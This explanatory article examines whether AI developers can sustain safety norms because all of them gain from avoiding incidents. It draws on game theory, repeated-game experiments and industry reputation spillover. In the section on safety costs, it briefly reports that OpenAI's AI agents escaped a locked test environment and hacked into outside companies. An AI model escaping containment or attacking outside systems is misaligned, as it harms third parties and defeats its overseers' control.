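# Shared upside in AI safety cooperation: can industry norms last because every developer gains from avoiding incidents?

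## The problem and where the idea comes from

Shared upside is the value each competing firm places on an outcome in which all of them keep to an acceptable level of safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applied the term to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and listed it among five factors that make them more likely to cooperate on safety. The gain comes mostly from avoiding incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm through failure or misuse. After an incident, a developer can lose customers and face scrutiny from regulators. Rivals that had no part in it may suffer too, because the public often judges an industry as a whole. Every developer is therefore better off when incidents are rare, which raises the question of why any of them would cut corners on safety.

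Askell and colleagues answer that a firm may want a safe industry and still expect to lose by being careful while its rivals hurry. A developer that skimps on testing while the others test thoroughly gets to market sooner and still benefits from the industry's good reputation. Economists call such a firm a free rider. The shared gain may still be large enough to sustain a safety norm, which is a practice that firms expect of one another, whether or not it is written down or enforced. That depends first on how much safety costs a firm and how much the firm gains from it.

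### What safety costs a developer and what it returns

Askell and colleagues define responsible development as building a system whose risks most people would consider tolerable, given how bad the possible harms are, and having acceptable evidence for their estimate of those risks. A developer has to test the system for safety and security, study its likely social effects before release, and be willing to delay or abandon it. Development can be more or less responsible, but they treat it as either responsible or not to keep the argument simple.

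Some of the cost is spending on data, testing and, at times, new technical research. Some comes from selling a weaker product or none. A self-driving car with a speed cap is safer but slower, and a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system on civil liberties grounds goes without the sales. Delay may cost the most, because the first company to market can patent its work or keep it secret, make it inconvenient for users to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its competitors do. A careful firm risks losing these advantages, and may never recover the loss through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

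In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. In September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

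Its rival Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling such a delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead if no rival slowed down as well.

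Safety also brings some ordinary commercial returns to set against these costs. Customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for the safe one. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), the companion post to the 2019 paper, points out that nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes. Unsafe products also damage a firm's reputation and invite lawsuits and burdensome rules. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years should take all of this into account, and in many industries companies do.

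Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the market for talent can encourage responsible practices. Anthropic asks new recruits who chose it for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it. This is an executive's account of their own strategy. Amodei also concedes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, so the rewards for caution did not always make up for these losses.

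### Why the usual incentives may be too weak

Customers can only reward safety they can see, and few can judge the safety of aviation software or complex machine learning models. Waiting to see which products fail exposes them and everyone else to those failures, some of which may be irreversible. Developers also have trouble predicting how a neural network will fail, so an overconfident company may underinvest in safety without meaning to.

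Better measurement would help, but there is little of it. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which counted 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The rise is hard to interpret because the count also goes up when more people use AI or when observers keep better records. The Index also found that results on responsible-AI benchmarks remain sparse compared with results on capability, so customers can compare what two models can do far more easily than how safe they are.

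Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver, and a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants, not the court that bought it. Liability law is meant to make the producer pay for such harm. Askell and colleagues argue that it does this badly when the harm is diffuse, as with declining trust in what people read online, or when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, liability gives it little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

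Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that many people, including US President Donald Trump, see civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect a safe future for AI. They may well be right about harms that a court can trace to one company and that the company can afford. The objection of Askell and colleagues concerns harms that can't be traced to one company or are too large for it to pay for.

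Regulation could fill the gap, but regulators know less about the systems than the developers do and may set rules that are too strict or too lax. They may also be slow, and companies can move elsewhere. In 2019 there was very little regulation aimed at AI. Several US states now have laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Yet the lead lawmakers behind three of those laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that the question of how to protect the public had become even more urgent as the companies raced.

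A company that sees all this can want stricter rules for everyone, including itself, as Microsoft did in 2018 when it asked for regulation of facial recognition. Askell and colleagues explain the request by arguing that safeguards against misuse may cost a developer more than they return if it can't be held liable and no rules bind its competitors.

### How a race defeats a common interest

Competition makes matters worse even where the usual incentives encourage some safety. Suppose several companies are racing to build similar systems, and each wants to finish as high as possible. If one cuts its spending on safety and uses the time and money to go faster, its expected place improves and its rivals' expected places get worse. The rivals can recover by making the same cut, so they do. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as if they had all remained careful, but each is now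 building a riskier system. In the extreme case, they cut safety so much that even the winner barely gains from winning.

The companion post describes how this might look inside a firm. A company has an image recognition model that performs very well, but its engineers have not yet properly evaluated it in real conditions. Although nobody involved wants an accident, the company fears that a competitor will release one first, so it releases the model anyway and gambles that limited in-house testing will be enough.

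Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They deliberately loosen an older definition by the philosopher Jon Elster, under which each party does better by not cooperating *whatever* the others do. In their version, each does better by not cooperating *given what it expects* the others to do. Assurance about its rivals could then sometimes make cooperation a firm's best choice in a single encounter, which Elster's definition rules out. For example, a firm that cuts corners only because it expects everyone else to do the same might stop if it learned otherwise.

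Here, cooperating means keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level, and defecting means falling below it. Cooperating firms can still try to build the better model, undercut each other's prices and hire away each other's staff, but they don't compete by being less careful. This separates a safety norm from a cartel. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but customers benefit, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving that problem. The airline industry is closer to the post's idea of cooperation. Airlines compete hard for passengers, and all of them benefit because governments oversee safety and investigate every accident in detail.

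Companies can cooperate to varying degrees rather than simply cooperating or defecting, and they can defect without intending to. It may also be unclear whether a rival is keeping to an agreement, which leaves no clear violation to respond to. Competition doesn't always reduce safety, either. Drug makers also care about being early, and Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard to a level most people accept.

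By 2026, people inside the AI companies were describing their own position in much the same way. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which said that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (reprinted in full in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing development as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest", and Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting. However, the statement concerns the speed of the whole field, and slowing that would mean giving up much more than a few weeks for testing. Amodei (2026) makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that Anthropic would unilaterally give outside evaluators employee-like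 access, but that limits on the rate of progress would need coordination across the industry.

The collective action problem may also explain less than it seems to. Thezvi argues that moving resources into safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, would be "selfishly good" for each company, and that all of them invest far too little in it. If so, part of the shortfall is a mistake that a firm could correct without waiting for the others. Askell and colleagues note that some collective action problems come from false beliefs about what cooperation and defection would bring, and that accurate information can solve those. The problem is harder to solve when a firm is right that defecting serves its interests.

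### The 2019 paper and its five factors

The paper's three authors all listed OpenAI as their affiliation. The companion post appeared on OpenAI's website on July 10, 2019, under the names of Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark. Clark later co-founded Anthropic and signed the 2026 statement. The authors were writing about their own employer's incentives, and they looked mainly at what the industry could do for itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shows why that might trouble a reader. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Readers can check the steps of the 2019 argument without trusting OpenAI, and the authors count legal penalties among the useful incentives. Their choice of subject may still have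 drawn attention toward voluntary measures.

Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, and much of their argument depends on this assumption. They do not believe it, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. They adopt it as a worst case because they think other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, will nearly always push companies toward more safety. The events of 2026 fit the assumption only loosely. Self-interest adequately explains why OpenAI paused training after its own breach. Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, and a company that cared only about profit would have less reason for such a delay, although one preparing to sell shares to the public may also profit from a reputation for caution.

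The paper also assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but concedes that it may not exist. Companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules, and some studies find that they often do better. If being first is worth little, firms have little reason to rush and the problem mostly goes away. But even without a finishing line, there is a race if several companies are competing to stay ahead and none has an entrenched lead, which fairly describes 2026. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, under pressure to justify them with ever better models, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending on AI over five years. It is less certain how much a lead is worth when rivals can close it in a few months.

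Five factors make a firm in such a race more likely to cooperate. High trust means that the firm is confident the others will cooperate too. Shared upside means that it places a high value on the outcome in which they all cooperate. Low exposure means that it loses little if it cooperates and its rivals do not. For example, when the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that did not, because the latter could not sell there. Low advantage means that a firm gains little by defecting while its rivals cooperate. A maker of USB connectors, for instance, gains nothing by making a plug that doesn't fit anyone's computer. Shared downside means that the expected loss is heavy if everyone defects.

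On shared upside, the post recommends drawing attention to the benefits of "establishing good safety norms early". These include "preventing incidents of AI failure and misuse" and standards based on "a shared understanding of emerging AI systems". Its example is Risk Salon, a series of events for people who work on fraud and risk at different companies. Of these benefits, only preventing incidents is valuable in itself. Early norms and common standards are ways to prevent incidents, and they can fail even when every company wants them to work.

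The factors also affect one another. If firms value mutual cooperation more, each has more reason to expect the others to cooperate, so trust rises. Trust can also fall when one company doubts a rival and cooperates less, which gives the rival reason to doubt it in turn.

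## What shared upside means in a payoff table

Askell and colleagues express their five factors with a payoff table, which lists what a firm can expect from each combination of its own choice and its rival's. With two developers, one firm's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Firm defects | *c* | *d* |

Shared upside is the size of *a*. A high *b* means low exposure, a low *c* means low advantage, and a low *d* means a strong shared downside. Each payoff is an expected value that already includes the chance of incidents, lawsuits and lost customers. (The 2019 paper's main text uses *b* and *c* as they appear here, but a footnote swaps them.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that risks losing market share while it does extra testing. That risk lowers the careful company's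 *b* and raises its competitors' *c*.

The remaining factor, trust, is the probability *p* that the firm assigns to its rival cooperating. A firm that cares only about its expected payoff will cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The left side is the average result of cooperating and the right side is the average result of defecting. Moving the terms around gives

*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*)

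Here *a* matters only through the difference *a* − *c*. A firm can therefore value a safe industry very highly and still defect if it expects to do slightly better as the only one that cuts corners.

### A single encounter

Suppose that *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1. Both firms prefer mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each, to mutual defection, worth 1. But if the rival cooperates, a firm gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the rival defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so a firm does better by defecting even if it trusts its rival to cooperate. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*.

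If *a* rises to 4.9, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection nearly doubles, from 2 to 3.9, but defecting is still better whether the other developer cooperates or defects. In a single encounter, a larger shared upside does not change which choice is better as long as *c* exceeds *a*.

At *a* = 6 the game changes. A firm that expects its rival to cooperate now does best by cooperating too, while one that expects defection still does best by defecting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) traces it to Rousseau and the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone. Together they can catch a stag, which is worth much more, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone may come home with nothing. The lowest probability of the rival cooperating at which cooperation is the firm's best choice, its trust threshold, is

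(*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

With *a* = 6 this is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and with *a* = 8 it falls to 0.25. It stays above zero as long as *d* exceeds *b*, so if each of two firms is sure the other will defect, both will defect, however much they would gain from a safe industry.

Which of these games describes AI safety probably depends on the norm. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This division is plausible because a developer gains far more when a rival delays its best model by months than when the rival runs an extra test. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis similarly analysed arms races both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from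 others.

People don't always choose the option with the higher payoff in the table. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed experiments on social dilemmas and concluded that people cooperate more when they have reason to believe others will not defect. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, that belief should have no effect, so the players presumably cared about something besides the stated payoffs.

Firms that want to cooperate may still disagree about how. A forum post, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, illustrates this with two friends choosing between two meeting places. One place is worth 20 to the first friend and 10 to the second, the other is worth the reverse, and missing each other is worth almost nothing to either. Similarly, developers could all want a common safety test, but each could hold out for the one that suits its own models.

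In some cases, developers share an upside from safety only when the possible harm is counted. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their earnings. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of disaster is above about 13%. Two firms that estimate that probability at 5% would see no gain from a safety norm.

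### When the same firms meet again

Developers release models year after year, so if one firm defects, others may punish it later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, repetition lets a player use its current move to reward or punish the other player's earlier moves.

The simplest case assumes that both firms cooperate until one defects, and that neither ever cooperates again after that. Let *w* be the weight on the future, meaning how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if the firm is impatient or thinks there may not be a next round. A firm that keeps cooperating gets *a* in every round, worth *a*/(1 − *w*) in total. A firm that defects gets *c* once and *d* from then on, worth *c* + *wd*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when

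*w* ≥ (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *d*)

With *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, the firm needs a weight of at least 0.5 if *a* = 3, but only 0.25 if *a* = 4. Raising *a* from 3 to 4 made no difference in a single encounter. Shared upside can therefore support a norm even when it is smaller than the reward for defecting, if firms expect to keep dealing with each other and can see what the others do. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI progress would make development more like a single encounter and weaken this effect.

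The loss from cooperating alone, *b*, has dropped out of the condition because each firm assumes the other will start by cooperating. A real firm can't be sure of that. Suppose *a* = 4 and *w* = 0.5, and each firm chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. Over the whole game, two conditional cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 2 each. If the plans differ, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 1. Repetition has made cooperation possible, but the game is now a stag hunt with a trust threshold of one third, so a firm will still defect if it thinks the chance of a cooperative rival is lower than that.

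Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested almost exactly this in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They had 266 New York University undergraduates play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for small sums of money. Each game had a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4 of continuing after each round. The payoffs *b* = 12, *c* = 50 and *d* = 25 stayed fixed, while the reward for mutual cooperation varied. The last two columns give the share of players who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

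| Payoff to mutual cooperation (*a*) | Weight on the future required | Cooperated, continuation chance 1/2 | Cooperated, continuation chance 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

A larger shared upside helped, especially when the players expected to meet again, but cooperation often failed even where the theory allowed it. With *a* = 40 and a continuation chance of 1/2, players were patient enough to sustain cooperation, but only 19% started by cooperating. Trust probably explains much of the gap. In that game, cooperating made sense only if a player thought the chance of meeting a cooperative partner was at least 72%. With *a* = 48 and a continuation chance of 3/4, a 16% chance was enough.

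A later paper by the same economists, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 subjects. In their seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round when the repeated-game condition held, compared with 14% when it did not. Cooperation also depended on the loss from cooperating alone, which the condition leaves out. In one version, where that loss was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation, cooperation stayed very low even though the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round.

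These experiments may overstate how well AI developers would cooperate, for two reasons. The students saw exactly what their partners had done, which rival developers often can't. They also learned from practice, playing between 23 and 77 repeated games each in the 2011 study, and the AI industry will not get dozens of fresh starts. In the students' first game with a continuation chance of 3/4, raising *a* from 32 to 40 increased cooperation only from 34% to 37%. On the other hand, companies can talk to each other, publish their policies and sign agreements, while the students played anonymously through computers.

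### Shared upside and its neighbours

All four payoffs affect cooperation, so it is easy to credit shared upside with an effect that comes from another factor. The next table starts from *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1 and improves one factor at a time by half a point. The last column is the trust threshold when the weight on the future is 0.75.

| Change | Weight on the future required | Trust threshold |
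|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Greater shared upside (*a* = 3.5) | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Lower exposure (*b* = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Lower advantage (*c* = 4.5) | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Greater shared downside (*d* = 0.5) | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Private return to safety (*a* = 3.5, *b* = 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.08 |

In this example, adding half a point of shared upside encourages cooperation more than the same change in advantage or shared downside if firms already trust each other. If they distrust each other, lowering exposure or making the shared downside worse would help more.

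Shared upside raises *a*, for example because customers buy more AI products when the whole industry is careful, while shared downside lowers *d*, for example because they abandon AI altogether when everyone is careless. The two can be confused because avoiding a disaster is also a gain. A low enough *d* can also change the game. With *d* = −2 and the other payoffs as before, a firm that expects its rival to defect does better by being careful alone and getting 0. But it still does better by defecting if the rival is careful, so each firm hopes the other will be the careful one. More trust that the rival will be careful then makes a firm less cautious, and Askell and colleagues exclude such cases from their claim that trust helps. The example also assumes that one careful firm can prevent the disaster. If one careless firm is enough to cause it, *b* falls along with *d*, and being careful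 alone doesn't protect a firm.

A private return to safety is what a firm gains from its own caution whatever its rivals do, and it raises both *a* and *b*. Suppose customers pay a careful firm an extra 2.5. Then *a* is 5.5 and *b* is 2.5, so the firm does better by cooperating even if it doesn't trust its rival. If customers pay the extra 2.5 only when both firms are careful, *a* is still 5.5 but *b* is 0, and cooperating is the better choice only if the firm thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. A company's spending on safety is therefore weak evidence that a common interest sustains a norm, because the company might have spent the money for the private return alone.

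*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how large this private return might be. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for further safety training. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a safer model lowers an agency's costs and wins it business from the others.

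This is a good reason to doubt that competition always erodes safety. But the frontier developer in this model is the provider, which may spend too little on safety. All the agencies benefit from its safety work and would collectively pay for more of it, but each negotiates its fee separately, and the provider captures only part of the benefit. The model also has only one provider, so developers don't race each other, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. It applies best to small, frequent errors that a customer will notice.

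### How the number of firms matters

With more than two firms, all of them can benefit greatly from a shared good even though each has little reason to contribute to it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may provide too little AI safety for this reason. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures but receives only part of the benefit, so it is tempted to free-ride.

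In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, each firm that complies with a safety norm pays 10 and produces benefits of 40, which are split equally so that every firm receives 4. If all ten comply, each receives 40, pays 10 and is left with 30. If one stops complying, it still receives 36 from the other nine and pays nothing, so it gains 6. It gains the same 6 however many others comply, because its own compliance costs it 10 and returns only 4. If every firm stops complying for this reason, each ends up with 0 instead of 30.

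With only two firms, each firm's compliance returns 20 to itself, more than the cost of 10, so both will comply without any agreement. With four firms the return equals the cost, and with five or more it is lower. Yet the shared upside is 30 per firm in every case, so it can't be used to predict whether firms will comply. The prospects for a norm depend on how much of the benefit from its own caution each firm keeps.

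The benefits may be uneven. If one of the ten firms has so much at stake that it receives 30% of the benefit of its own compliance, it gets back 12 for a cost of 10, so it will comply whatever the others do. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states and suggest that a great power might enforce AI safety standards out of self-interest. A dominant developer could be in the same position, although it would also have the most to lose if smaller rivals used its caution to catch up.

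Repetition can help a larger group too. If a single defection ended all cooperation, the ten firms would need to place a weight of only 6/36, or about 0.17, on the future. But that threat is hard to believe, because the other nine firms would have to notice the defection and then give up a benefit worth 30 to each of them to punish one firm.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds a "classic free-rider problem" among self-interested frontier AI companies. It also argues that they would all profit from avoiding an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because they would keep the public's trust. Both can be true, as they are for the ten firms. The paper concludes that a legal mandate might raise the companies' profits by making each of them pay its share.

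### The tragedy of the AI commons

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, used a computer model to study when voluntary AI ethics guidelines might work. The model has 100 AI researchers, who form groups of 1 to 20 that represent laboratories, university departments and the like. Each researcher starts with the same endowment and either gives up part of it to follow a proposed norm or ignores the norm. If enough members of a group follow the norm, everyone in the group keeps what they have left. If too few do, there is some probability that everyone in the group loses a fraction of their endowment, including those who followed the norm.

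Behaviour then spreads by imitation. The model repeatedly picks two researchers at random, and the first may copy the second, and is more likely to if the second's behaviour has a higher payoff. A few researchers change their behaviour at random. In most conditions, either nearly everyone ends up defecting or the population has two stable states, universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Universal cooperation is rarely the only stable state.

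Cooperation did best in small groups, when it required little sacrifice and when the researchers perceived a high risk of serious harm. Group size matters because one member's cooperation makes a difference only if the group would otherwise fall just short of the number it needs. Suppose a group needs half of its members to cooperate, and half of all researchers do. One member's choice then decides the outcome 50% of the time in a group of two, 38% in a group of five and 18% in a group of twenty. Cooperating is worthwhile only if the member gives up less than that share of the expected loss. When hardly anyone cooperates, one more person almost never changes the outcome, which explains why universal defection is so hard to leave.

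LaCroix and Mohseni recommend norms that are easy to follow, small and decentralised groups, voluntary participation, accurate estimates of risk, and separate proposals instead of large packages. They offer these as tentative hypotheses to check against evidence. In their appendix's formula for average payoffs, the weights on each strategy's payoffs add up to that strategy's share of the population instead of one, so the formula as printed favours whichever strategy is already common. The reasoning about group size holds without the formula, but the exact conditions for cooperation may not.

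Experiments support the result about risk. According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), human groups that must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss succeed mostly when the risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for two AI firms facing a common disaster. In their model, only racing is possible when the risk is low, and only restraint when it is high. In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, however, cooperation depends on *perceived* risk. They suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That seems short-sighted for a norm that has to last, because developers who learn that a warning was exaggerated may discount the next one.

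The advice about small groups is harder to apply to frontier developers. In the model, each group succeeds or fails separately, and cooperation spreads because researchers copy people in groups that did well. Frontier developers are closer to a single group, since they share many of the same customers, regulators and critics. If three of them form a club with strict standards, a careless fourth can still cause an incident that hurts them all. Smaller agreements may be easier to reach, but they don't reduce the number of firms that can cause such an incident. The finding is more encouraging if it means only that an industry with few leading firms has better prospects for cooperation than one with many.

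Imitation is also a poor description of how large companies behave. A developer can look ahead, watch particular rivals and respond to what they do. Some newer models allow for this. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), some players give up part of their payoff to observe their situation and then adapt, which raises cooperation considerably under certain conditions. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets cost and risk change with the level of cooperation instead of holding them fixed. Stable cooperation is then possible even at low risk if cooperating costs very little, but the population can always collapse into universal free riding, depending partly on how many cooperate at the start.

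Finally, LaCroix and Mohseni assume that everyone who chooses to cooperate does so, and they include no rewards or penalties. An AI developer could endorse a testing standard in public but shorten the tests when a deadline approaches, getting credit for cooperating while keeping most of the savings from defecting. A penalty for defecting, however, would lower *c*, and a large enough one would make cooperation worthwhile even in a big group.

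## When one firm's incident costs its rivals

A legal penalty falls on the firm responsible, but public distrust can also spread to firms that did nothing wrong. Each firm's conduct affects the industry's collective reputation, which is the public's opinion of the industry as a whole. The effect of one firm's incident on the others is called spillover.

The economist Jean Tirole modelled the idea in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In the model, outsiders know only some of what each member of a group has done, so they judge members partly by the group's record. Members of a distrusted group gain less from behaving well, because outsiders may not notice, so they are more likely to behave badly and confirm the distrust. Newcomers can inherit a bad reputation from members who left long ago, so a brief period of misconduct can do lasting damage.

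In *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002), Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett apply similar reasoning to companies. They treat an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that every firm uses and any firm can damage.

Applied to AI, the argument is that customers, voters and officials can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, so after an incident they distrust every developer. Each developer then loses sales or freedom to operate, so each gains when its rivals are safe. Any of these steps could fail. People may know exactly who was at fault, their distrust may do the other firms little harm, or the other firms may pick up the culprit's customers.

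### How blame changes the incentives

Suppose four developers compete. A careless one has a 10% chance each year of an incident that costs it 100. Being careful removes that risk and costs 12. The table shows each firm's expected yearly loss.

| Effect of an incident on each rival | Loss per firm if all are careless | Cost per firm if all are careful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 |
| Lost trust worth 25 | 17.5 | 12 |
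| Lost trust worth 25, new customers worth 20 | 11.5 | 12 |

If an incident hurts only the firm that causes it, caution costs the firms more than it saves them, so they have no shared upside. If an incident also costs each rival 25 in lost trust, careless firms expect to lose 17.5 each: 10 from their own incidents and 2.5 from the incidents of each of the other three firms. They would each save 5.5 if all of them were careful. But if each rival also gains customers worth 20 from the firm responsible, it loses only 5 per incident, and there is again no shared upside.

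In all three cases, a firm that cuts corners while the others are careful expects to lose 10 instead of 12. Spillover does not reduce that temptation. It increases each firm's expected loss when every firm is careless, which helps only if firms expect one defection to lead the others to cut corners too. By the condition for repeated games, a firm in the second case must give the future a weight of at least 2/7.5, or about 0.27, to stay careful. In the other two cases, no weight is high enough.

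Collective blame can even weaken a firm's own reasons for caution. Suppose caution costs only 8 a year. If the public knows who caused an incident, the culprit loses the full 100, so a firm will pay for caution whatever its rivals do. If the public can't tell and each of the four firms loses 25, a firm that prevents its own incidents saves only 2.5 a year. All four would be better off paying 8 than losing 10, but none has a reason to pay alone. Spillover therefore supports a safety norm better when it adds to the culprit's loss than when it replaces part of that loss.

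### Chemical plants, reactors and German cars

Much of the evidence on spillover comes from event studies of share prices. Researchers use the movement of the whole market to estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the accident in the days around it, and attribute any difference from the actual movement to the accident. That difference reflects everything investors expect to follow, including lost customers, lawsuits and new rules, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

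*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) applied the method to the US chemical industry. It found that an accident at one company could lower the share prices of others, and that this harm shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care, a programme of self-regulation. Whether the programme also made plants safer is a separate question that affects firms' incentives. If a programme can reassure investors without preventing accidents, it protects firms' share prices from rivals' accidents and gives firms less reason to care whether those accidents happen.

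Investors don't always treat all firms alike after an accident. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the worst accident in the chemical industry's history. Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten (1994) studied 47 other US chemical firms and found that their shares fell significantly, but less for firms that had previously told investors more about their environmental position. A firm that can protect itself this way has a stronger private reason to be open, but also less to fear from a careless rival.

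The reactor accident at Three Mile Island had a similar effect on electric utilities. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis (1983) found that the shares of utilities with nuclear plants fell more than those of utilities without them. Robert Bowen, Richard Castanias and Lane Daley (1983) also found that the accident harmed other nuclear utilities. Investors knew which company owned the damaged reactor, so they presumably marked down the others because those companies ran similar reactors and would face the same stricter regulators.

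So spillover can happen even when people know who was at fault. An incident can reveal something true about every system of the same kind, and a well-informed person would then trust all of them less. This strengthens the argument in one way as it applies to AI developers, since their models share many methods and weaknesses. To escape the spillover, a careful firm would have to show that its own systems don't have the same fault, because becoming better known wouldn't be enough.

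Car sales provide more direct evidence about customers. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues (2019) used a model of vehicle demand to estimate the effect on other German carmakers. They estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost US sales of about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion, because of the scandal. A separate comparison of sales trends also suggested that the scandal hurt these carmakers, as did data on internet searches and the mood of social media posts.

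Their model also separates effects that an event study combines. The other German firms gained some buyers who turned away from Volkswagen, but they lost more because the scandal damaged the reputation of German cars. They also lost some buyers who turned away from diesel. The reputational damage fell on German carmakers as a group, even though BMW and Mercedes-Benz were independent of Volkswagen. The group that customers blame may therefore be narrower than the whole industry. With AI, it could be chatbot makers, American companies or the few frontier developers, and firms outside that group might gain.

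### When rivals gain

An air crash can benefit an airline's close competitors even when it harms the industry. Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal (1998) studied how other airlines' shares moved after a crash. The more an airline's routes overlapped with those of the airline that crashed, the better its shares did, which suggests that passengers switched to it. Shares of airlines with little overlap tended to fall, which suggests that some people also flew less.

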